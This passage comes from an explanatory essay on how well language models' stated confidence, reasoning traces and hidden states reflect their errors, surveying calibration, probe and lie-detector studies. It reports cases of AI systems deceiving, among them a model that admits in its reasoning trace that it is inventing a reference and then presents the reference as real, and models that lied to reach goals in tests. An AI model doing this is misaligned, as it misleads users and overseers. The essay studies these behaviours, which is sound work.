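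In a betting test, they took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They first asked a model for its own estimate. In a separate conversation, they gave it $100 and the market's probability, which was 45.4% for that question, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that thinks "yes" has a 70% chance should bet on "yes", because the market is selling it too cheaply. If the model has to maximise the logarithm of its money, the right stake comes from the Kelly formula:

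share of money to bet on "yes" = (own probability − market probability) ÷ (1 − market probability)

Here that is 0.246 ÷ 0.546, or about $45 of the $100.

Six of the seven models always chose the right side in a practice round with a fair coin, so they understood the task. On the real questions, each model bet on the side favoured by its own estimate at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their estimates more often than not. With the logarithmic goal, most models would have come closer to the bets their estimates implied by betting nothing.

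Seeing the market's price can't easily explain this. If a model lowers its estimate from 70% towards the market's 45.4%, "yes" is still underpriced by that estimate unless it falls below 45.4%. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. If an estimate was already close to the market's, a small change between conversations would be enough to reverse the bet. The betting prompt printed in the paper also has only one worked example, which ends with a bet on "yes" and may have led some models to bet the same way.

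In another test, Pal and colleagues asked models 400 trivia questions and recorded each model's confidence. They then asked the questions again and offered a search tool that would give "reliably correct answers", to be used only if the model was unsure. They set no threshold for being unsure. A model scored 1 if it searched less and less often as its confidence rose, and 0 if there was no relation. Most scores were positive but well short of 1. Mistral's searches had almost no relation to its stated confidence, and Llama's searches had almost no relation to P(True), the probability it gave to its answer being true.

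In the last test, the researchers, acting as the user, told each model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. A model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident. GPT-4o mini came fairly close to this, with an average score of 0.88 across four sets of questions, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. The test compared this behaviour with probabilities and repeated answers, not with stated confidence.

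It also produced the clearest evidence that a contradiction may come from how confidence is measured. On a set of factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 when the researchers measured its confidence by agreement among repeated answers, so it tended to defend the answers it gave consistently. With P(True) as the measure, the same model scored −0.89 on the same questions, which would mean that it defended its answers most when it was least confident. Pal and colleagues accept that perhaps none of their measures matches the belief a model acts on, and add that a model may have no single fixed confidence.

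A model's stated confidence predicts whether it will later stand by its answer, which is evidence that the confidence figure is connected to what the model does next. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), it predicts this better than it predicts whether the answer is right. But even if stated confidence predicts which answers a model will withhold, the model may not withhold enough of them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, much as Kalai and colleagues had proposed, and then raised the penalty. The models hardly changed how often they declined to answer. They lost many points when penalties were high, although a simple rule based on their own stated confidence would have avoided much of the loss.

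On this evidence, the models differ from both Scott Alexander's exam guesser, who would stop guessing once wrong answers lost marks, and the patient who believes his own invented memories. Like the patient, they kept answering, but when asked for their confidence, they gave figures that could have been used to decide which answers to withhold. Some information about their errors affected the confidence they stated but had little effect on whether they answered.

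### Reasoning traces that admit a guess

Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working in a reasoning trace, which is often hidden from users or shown only in part. The trace can contain doubts that the answer leaves out. OpenAI's system card for o1, a safety report from December 2024, describes cases where the model wrote in its trace that it was inventing a reference, then presented the reference as real in its answer. In a hypothetical case, a user asks for a biography of Margaret Ellery. The model writes in its trace that it can't recall one and will have to make up a plausible title, then recommends *Margaret Ellery: A Life in Botany* in its answer without expressing doubt.

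A model might settle on an answer for one reason and give a different one in its reasoning trace. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this question and concludes that traces are often only weakly connected to the process that produces the answer.

This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a trace as an explanation, but a trace in which the model says it made up a title still supports a narrower conclusion. The trace is part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so that statement was available to the model at every word of the recommendation, and the recommendation still sounded sure. Whatever caused the model to choose that title, this is a counterexample to the claim that a model with any sign of its own ignorance would hedge.

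A model's admission in its reasoning trace that it is inventing a title could be wrong, since it might then name a real book. Researchers could treat admissions as a sign of error only if they showed that the references a model admits to inventing are false more often than its other references. A trace without an admission does not show that the model had no doubts, and a few admissions are not enough to estimate how many of a model's confident errors come with one.

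Milder expressions of doubt in a trace are harder to interpret. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary instruction-tuned models with versions trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They rated how decisively each step was worded and compared the ratings with estimates of the model's internal confidence. The table shows the results on graduate-level science questions for one of these estimates, based on how concentrated the model's token probabilities were.

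| Model | Decisiveness of wording | Confidence from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to reason | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Training on worked solutions made both models sound much less sure, with more self-questioning and self-correction. Llama's probabilities became slightly more concentrated. Qwen's became less concentrated, but this change was much smaller than the change in its wording. The hesitation seems to be partly a style that the models learned from the solutions, just as the model trained on Classical Chinese learned the humble style of ministers.

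Token probabilities may be a particularly poor guide here, though. "Wait, let me check that" can be easy to predict at some points in a solution, and its high probability doesn't show whether the model's result is doubtful. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with an estimate based on whether the model wrote consistent steps when it continued again from the same point.

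A trace can still hold useful information about errors, even if its hesitations are partly stylistic. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 270 questions in mathematics and general knowledge, and controlled how long it could reason before it stated an answer and a confidence. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC was 0.85. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers don't fully explain the gain.

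They then gave the traces to a separate model, GPT-4o mini, which estimated how likely DeepSeek was to give each of the answers under consideration. More evenly spread estimates indicated greater uncertainty. With the longest traces, this measure detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84, close to DeepSeek's own 0.85. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek estimates its uncertainty by writing out alternatives and then summarizing what it has written, and that it has no internal measure of uncertainty to draw on.

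The match between the two scores is weaker support for this than it looks. Two measures can predict errors equally well for different reasons, and the correlation between DeepSeek's confidence and the reader's uncertainty had a magnitude of only 0.57. The reader may also have had help from its list of possible answers, because the prompt for generating that list included an instruction to put the correct answer on it. If the researchers supplied that answer, every wrong answer from DeepSeek had at least one alternative on the list, while a right answer might have had none. DeepSeek also had instructions to keep reassessing its confidence in the trace, so the reader could sometimes find its doubts stated there.

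The study's other results suggest that DeepSeek had information about its errors before it wrote any reasoning. Podolak and Verma sampled ten short answers to each question, without a reasoning trace, and calculated their semantic entropy. This detected errors in the most common answer with an AUROC of 0.88, when the model's stated confidence was still close to useless. The model's probabilities therefore contained a signal of error that its stated confidence didn't reflect. Writing out the alternatives may have allowed the model to express this information, as Podolak and Verma argue, but a signal could also have been present in the hidden states from the start.

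## Signs of error in hidden states behind confident answers

Before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning, the spread of its sampled answers predicted its errors well, while its stated confidence barely did. Researchers use probes to look for similar signs of error in a model's hidden states, before the model turns them into words. Since 2023, they have found such signs in many models, even when the answers sound completely sure. They have had more trouble working out what the probes detect and whether the models use it.

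### From labelled answers to a held-out score

Researchers train a probe on hidden states from answers already labelled right or wrong, then test it on new answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) leave out refusals and use separate sets of labelled answers to train the probe, choose which layer it reads and compute the final score.

In an invented example, the questions ask for birth years and each hidden state has only two numbers. (The models in early probe studies had 4,096 per layer.) Fitting the classifier to several thousand labelled replies gives this formula:

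score = 1.5 × first number − 2 × second number + 0.2

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), turns the score into a probability that the reply is right. The table shows this probability for five held-out replies.

| Reply | Hidden state | Score | Probability of being right | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, 1879 | 1.0, 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.79 | Right |
| Darwin, 1809 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | Right |
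| Mendel, 1822 | 0.2, 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.38 | Right |
| Linnaeus, 1708 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.55 | Wrong |
| Ellery, 1867 | 0.1, 0.9 | −1.45 | 0.19 | Wrong |

Three right replies and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right reply has the higher score in every pair except Mendel and Linnaeus, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

### True and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect signs of error in hidden states. To predict text, a model needs some record of whether the last sentence was true, because that affects what comes next. For example, a writer may well follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by saying that this is an old misconception, but is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" by discussing the other planets.

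Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, inventions and animals. They trained a small neural network on a model's hidden states for five topics, then tested it on the sixth. It classified an average of 71% of sentences correctly for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would get about 50%. OPT got 54% right when asked directly, with a few solved examples. A classifier trained on another language model's representations of the same sentences also got 54%, which suggests that the wording revealed little about whether a sentence was true. The 71% and 83% are slightly inflated because they come from whichever of five layers did best on the test topics.

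The classifier did worse on sentences that the model wrote itself, which matter more for judging its tone. OPT generated 245 factual statements, about half of them true. The classifier labelled 56% to 64% of them correctly, depending on the layer, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76. It labelled too many as true, and a stricter cut-off raised the best accuracy to 71%.

A model can write a falsehood and then register it as false without having lied, despite the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper. They point out that a model commits to each token before generating the rest of the sentence. Given "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest. Few true endings were available after "smallest". A signal of error that appears only once the sentence is complete comes too late to change that sentence, though it could still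 prompt a correction in the next one.

Later that year, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined why a probe and a model's own answers disagree. Asked "Is Sting a police officer?", a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while a probe on its hidden states gave a 0.9 probability that "yes" was wrong. It is tempting to say that the model knew better, but they distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

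- **Confabulation:** the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others.

The quotation marks are theirs, and they stress that they aren't attributing intention to the model. Only the second kind resembles what happens when a speaker has the right answer and gives another. In tests of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions, it was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, while the probe's were right 71.0% of the time. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the model got 61.8% and the probe 62.5%. On science questions, the model got 84.1%, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average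 of the two 90.5%, so each had information that the other lacked.

The probe also had an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge, because it had been trained on thousands of labelled answers. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its replies beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Much of the apparent gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs may come from comparing a probe trained on the task with a model that wasn't.

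### Right answers that the model rarely gives

Earlier probes often read the hidden state at the last token of the reply. Orgad and colleagues improved on them by reading it at the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table compares AUROCs for detecting errors on trivia, WinoBias (which tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to) and mathematics. The first column of scores shows the best result from the model's output probabilities, including P(True).

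| Model and test | Output probabilities | Probe at end of question | Probe at answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

At the end of the question, the model hasn't written anything yet, so the probe can detect only how likely the model is to get that question right. These scores are already well above chance. A person could similarly notice that a question is obscure without considering any particular answer. The higher scores in the last column show that the hidden states also contain information about the answer the model gave. On Llama's trivia answers, though, the probe was only slightly better than the output probabilities.

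In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues ruled out question difficulty as an explanation. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. All 30 answered the same question, so a probe that had learned only which questions are hard would do no better than picking at random.

Suppose 22 of the 30 replies about Margaret Ellery give 1867 and three give 1871, the right year. A majority vote picks 1867. If the probe scores the 1871 replies higher, it picks 1871, even though the model nearly always writes something else.

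In the real experiment, using the probe to choose among Mistral's answers raised accuracy on all three tests. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. A majority vote would pick the wrong answer to such questions, so random choice is the fairer comparison. The researchers compared the probe with both methods and concluded that a model can encode which answer is right and still keep giving a wrong one. They suggest that the model's tendency to produce likely text may override whatever favors the truth, but they didn't test that explanation.

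They also found that the signal is weak for errors the model makes consistently. They trained separate probes to recognise different patterns of error in the 30 replies. Questions that produced more than ten different answers were easy to identify, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 across four models. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. Repeated sampling also misses these consistent errors, so they are where a reliable probe would be most useful.

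### A probe that corrects overconfident forecasts

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) compares the probability a model states for its own forecast with the output of a probe trained to predict whether the forecast would prove correct. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers trained to answer questions about future events from news articles. Across repeated runs, it stated an average confidence of about 50% but was right about 37% of the time. The probe used hidden states from layer 21 of 36, combined across many tokens of the model's reasoning. The researchers also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without changing the models.

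| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

When Eternis-Forecaster stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The probe's estimates were much closer to the actual rates. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a well-calibrated confidence that the model distorts when it states a number.

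For this model, that conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The probe and the stated probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, so the stated probabilities had lost little of the useful information but were on the wrong scale. Anyone with a record of past forecasts could correct the scale without a probe, by reading "93%" as 70% and "75%" as 44%. The same researchers tried a similar correction on mathematics problems, with a model trained to state its confidence accurately. The corrected figures had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe had a higher AUROC than any other measure.

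The GLM results are better evidence that the models had information they didn't express. Both probes had higher AUROCs than the stated probabilities, and rescaling those probabilities couldn't close the gap. But some of the reasoning the probes read already contained an answer or a probability. After the researchers removed those cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe still had a clear lead of 0.11, while the lead for GLM-4.7-Flash fell to 0.055, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

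The probes may simply be detecting whether the articles in the prompt point clearly to one outcome. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76, which it could have reached largely by detecting this difference in clarity. Clear articles would be a sensible basis for confidence, but that would not mean the model had checked its own forecast.

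The researchers also made a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning first, and its stated confidence hardly changed. When the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing even from the model's less likely candidates. The researchers call such confident errors "genuine ignorance", meaning that the model didn't know the answer, whereas Mistral sometimes encoded the right answer but gave a wrong one. The larger model could still have encoded that its answer was doubtful.

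### Familiar names and made-up facts

Such probes don't show what the model does with the information. Two groups have traced a more specific signal, which responds to whether the model recognises a name, and have changed it to test its effect.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Researchers call these directions features. For each feature, they calculated

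separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and did the reverse for unknown names. Some features responded almost exclusively to one group, across all four types of name. The best unknown-name feature in the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, responded to the player "Wilson Brown", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The known-name feature responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine".

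The researchers then added one of these directions to the hidden states of the chat version of the model, at the name and at the end of the question. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller model decline almost every time. It also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

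These pushes were strong, about twice the size of the hidden state, so they could have produced behaviour that never occurs normally. In another test, which avoids this problem, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write anything in the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is good evidence that the model normally uses this direction when it declines to answer. The effects were similar but smaller in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

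Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, retrieve facts about a name. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-name direction made them attend less. The direction therefore affects both whether the model declines to answer and how strongly it retrieves facts.

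The signal had much less effect on the answer to a direct question: "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The model favoured "yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead Claude to say it lacks the information are active by default. When a question names someone Claude recognises, such as Michael Jordan, known-answer features suppress these default features and Claude answers. When the name is invented, such as Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and Claude declines to answer. When the researchers activated the known-answer features or suppressed the ones behind refusal, Claude quite consistently claimed that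 Batkin played chess.

The same failure can happen without any steering, when a name is familiar but the fact isn't. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* of a name familiar enough to suppress a refusal even though Claude may lack the relevant knowledge. If Margaret Ellery were real, the steps might go like this:

1. The model has seen her name in several lists of botanists, so it activates the known-name features.
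2. These suppress the features that would have led it to decline.
3. The model begins its reply in the usual way, with "Margaret Ellery was born on".
4. A date has to come next, but the model has only weak associations with many dates.
5. Sampling picks 9 June 1867.

The model sounds sure because it recognised her name, not because it found her birthday, so its unhedged wording is at best evidence of familiarity. The argument from error is partly right here, since the model has switched off one warning before writing the date. But the model may still spread probability over forty years, and other features may still respond to the uncertainty.

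Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. They measured it just before the reply, using only questions that the model had tried to answer. In ordinary text, the feature responds to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to represent information being unknown or undisclosed, which isn't necessarily the model's own lack of information. Still, it was often active before answers that the model should have declined to give.

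### Whether hallucinating models show signs of deception

Scott Alexander also relied on a claim about features to argue that a model knows it is guessing. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that when researchers watch a model hallucinate, it "activates features related to deception" and so fails a lie detector test. The essay doesn't name the researchers, and none of the studies above reports this result. The idea may come from the vocabulary of early probe studies. Azaria and Mitchell used "lying" in the title of a paper about a classifier trained partly on sentences they had written themselves, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Liu, Casper and colleagues cite several papers that likened mismatches between probes and answers to deception.

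More recent work separates hallucination from lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as unintentional falsehoods and lying as knowingly producing falsehoods for some further purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to achieve something. This excludes hallucinations, and even known falsehoods if the model has no intent to deceive. Alexander's student, who hopes the teacher will mistake an invented essay for a knowledgeable one, meets this definition, but a model that offers "John Smith" as its best guess doesn't obviously do so.

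Alexander's claim holds only if the features respond to deception itself, not to something that accompanies it. A feature's name is poor evidence of this. DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models with Secret Agenda, which reliably got them to lie when lying helped them reach a goal. Features that software had labelled "deception" rarely activated during these lies, and steering with more than 100 of them failed to stop the lying. In a second test, about insider trading, unlabelled features did separate deceptive replies from compliant ones. So hidden states may well differ when a model deceives, but a feature's label doesn't show that it is responsible.

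Trained lie detectors have a similar problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used 8,916 replies from three models, some answering as ordinary assistants and some playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B separated true replies from false ones well, but in that test every false reply followed a prompt to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers put true and false replies after the same prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

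They also built tests in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate wrong answers that followed the formatting instruction as more truthful than correct answers that didn't. In another test, the false answer was the more likely continuation of the preceding text. AUROCs on this test ranged from 0.40 to 1.00, so some probes were partly tracking how likely a reply was.

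This matters for Alexander's claim because an invented date is often an improbable one. A detector that partly tracks probability might respond to it even if nothing like deception is happening in the model. Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe that did well on every test, which no earlier probe had done. On the characters' replies, its AUROC was 0.98, against 0.94 for the best earlier probe. But they kept only questions that the model answers correctly as an ordinary assistant, so even a perfect score would show only that the probe detects departures from what the model normally says. It would not show what happens when the model has no answer.

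In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect their own lies, using examples from 12 situations. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new ones. The labels were uncertain, since about a quarter changed when another model, GPT-5, reviewed them with full information about each case.

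Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of these "lies" may have been confabulations. In one situation, earlier examples taught a model that a star marked the correct option. The model then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star. The part of the computation that produced the explanation may have had no access to the reason for the choice. The researchers didn't test this directly, but Alexander's critics raised the same possibility about hallucination. A detector trained on these "lie" labels couldn't rule it out.

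Sarfati and colleagues use "lie detector" in yet another sense, to mean a probe that detects influences the written reasoning leaves out, whether or not there is any attempt to mislead. They removed news articles from the forecaster's prompt one at a time. In 107 of the 460 cases where this clearly changed the forecast, the written reasoning showed no corresponding change. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those cases.

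The claim about deception features therefore has little support, though it could still be true. The error probes and name features support the more modest claims that hidden states often differ between right and wrong answers, and that in some models an unfamiliar name activates a signal that makes the model less likely to answer.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe can predict errors from information that the model never uses for that purpose. Suppose a hidden state encodes that Ellery was a minor botanist and that the question asks for an exact date. The model needs both facts to write a sensible reply, but neither represents doubt about the answer. A probe trained on thousands of replies labelled right or wrong can learn that exact dates for minor figures are usually wrong. The probe would then have learned the link between those facts and error from the researchers' labels,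 and the model might not represent that link at all.

Mistral's 30 answers are harder to explain this way, because the probe distinguished between answers to the same question. But Orgad and colleagues, who describe their probe as a diagnostic tool, only read the hidden states. They didn't test whether altering what the probe had found would change the model's wording. The forecasting study has the same limit. The strongest evidence that a model uses such information comes from the unknown-name direction, because removing it changed how often the model declined to answer. That result doesn't show that the direction also controls whether an answer contains "probably".

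The information a probe finds may also be specific to one kind of task. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most appeared to transfer, but the scoring rule favored that result. It counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case the signal had reversed, so no score could fall below 0.5. When the researchers subtracted the score obtainable from output probabilities, little of the transfer remained, except between similar tasks such as two sets of factual questions. If a model had a single internal signal of error, a probe that found it in trivia answers should also work on sentiment analysis. The researchers conclude that models have several separate signals of truth, each tied to a particular skill, but each probe may instead have learned cues specific to its dataset.

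A probe that finds nothing isn't conclusive either. Liu, Casper and colleagues note that a model may use a feature that a probe misses, for instance because a linear formula can't extract it. A probe can also fail because the model recalls a false association in much the same way as a true one, leaving little difference to detect. Even where hidden states contain a good signal of accuracy, the model may base its stated confidence on something else, since researchers have found nearly perpendicular directions for accuracy and stated confidence.

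## Confident errors with no inner warning

Probes that predict errors well on average could still miss some errors. The probes Orgad and colleagues built, for example, had trouble with questions on which a model kept repeating the same wrong answer. If nothing in the hidden states distinguishes some confident falsehoods from truths, the conclusion of the argument from error is correct for those falsehoods, even if the argument fails as a general rule.

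*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that models can be confidently wrong with no internal sign of the error. It concludes that hidden states encode how a model recalls information, not whether the information is true. A revised version, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, claims only that hidden states *mainly* reflect recall.

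### Errors built on a real association

A model asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may write "Chicago". Obama's name often appears near Chicago's in the training text, so the association is real, but he wasn't born there. Asked the same about Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned almost nothing, the model may write "Portland" in an equally confident tone. Cheang and colleagues call the Chicago error an associated hallucination and the Portland error an unassociated one.

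To sort real errors this way, they used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The prompts didn't cover birthplaces, so the Obama and Johnston examples are only illustrations. After each wrong answer, they ran the model again with attention to the person's name blocked, so that later positions in the text couldn't draw on it. They measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

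LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. For Mistral-7B the share was 14%. A lower cut-off would have raised these shares by moving some errors from the unassociated group to the associated one.

When a model correctly recalls a fact about a person, its early layers gather information about the person at the position of their name. Its middle layers carry that information to the end of the prompt, and its late layers pick out the answer. Disrupting any of these steps changed the model's output about as much for associated errors as for correct answers, but much less for unassociated errors.

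The hidden states at the end of the prompt showed the same pattern. Cheang and colleagues measured how similar these states were within each group, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, because each person's details had made the states differ. For unassociated errors it was still about 0.5, because little information about the person had reached these states and they mostly reflected the wording that all the prompts shared. The model's probabilities for unassociated errors were also spread over many answers, much as in the invented example of Ellery's forty possible birth years. For associated errors and correct answers, the probabilities were concentrated on a few answers.

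The table shows how well various detectors separated LLaMA's errors from its correct answers, as AUROCs.

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
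| Person's monthly Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The sorting rule partly explains the low scores. It defines associated errors as those that depend on the person's name more than an average correct answer does, so a probe that detects only this dependence is bound to fail on them. But the rule didn't sort errors by how false they were. If the hidden states had also carried a clear sign of falsehood, the probes could have learned to detect it from their 2,000 labelled examples, and they mostly didn't learn to do so.

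An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the revised claim fits the results better than the original. The probes may also have read the wrong position. In this study, they read the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results by reading the answer itself.

The high scores for unassociated errors may be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. A predictor that used Wikipedia page views instead of the model's hidden states scored 0.87. Much of what the probes detect could be how obscure a person is.

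*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that as the association between the names in a question and its answer grew stronger, models stated higher confidence and gave the same answer more often over ten runs, even when they were wrong. In the group of questions with the strongest associations, most hallucination detectors did barely better than chance.

### What refusal training can learn

Developers can teach a model to decline questions by fine-tuning it on its own errors, with the wrong answers replaced by refusals. This works only if new errors have something in common with the training examples. Cheang and colleagues tried it separately for each kind of error, using 1,000 errors of that kind and 1,000 correct answers that the model was to keep giving. They then tested the result on 200 new questions of each type.

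After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of the new questions that had produced unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had originally answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors helped little, and the model still declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

This matters most for famous people. For the least popular people in the study, 5% of LLaMA's answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. A filter that removed every unassociated error and nothing else would leave 66 of every 100 answers about the most popular people. Of those 66, 14 (21%) would still be wrong, and they would be the errors that most resemble correct recall.

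### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also give a confident wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call these errors CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". They found questions that a model reliably got right, then asked them again after a short introduction, such as a message from a child who begins "I'm working on a big school project" and asks for help with the tricky parts.

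In one case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but after the child's message it answered "hydrogen gas." The acid produces hydrogen gas when it reacts with many metals, so the error seems to come from a related fact about the acid.

Simhi and colleagues give the probability of this answer as 0.98, but they measured only its first token. Both answers begin with "hydrogen", so that figure can't show which gas the model was more likely to name. The semantic entropy is better evidence, because it was almost zero, which means the model's repeated answers agreed in meaning.

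Their second introduction is less neutral, because it describes a student called Bob who only needs to pass a hard test and says that guessing is better than leaving a blank. The model may have been playing a weak student, much like Scott Alexander's exam guesser.

Some of the paper's examples may not be errors. The researchers marked Gemma's answer "species richness" wrong because the answer key listed "biodiversity", although species richness is the usual name for the number of species in an area. Another model answered that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is right for the 2018 series, but the key listed June Lockhart, from the original. When the researchers later checked 40 supposed errors, they found only one they had marked too strictly, so such cases may be uncommon.

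### Crossing knowledge with certainty

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended this work into a two-way table that sorts wrong answers by whether the model has the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one it gave.

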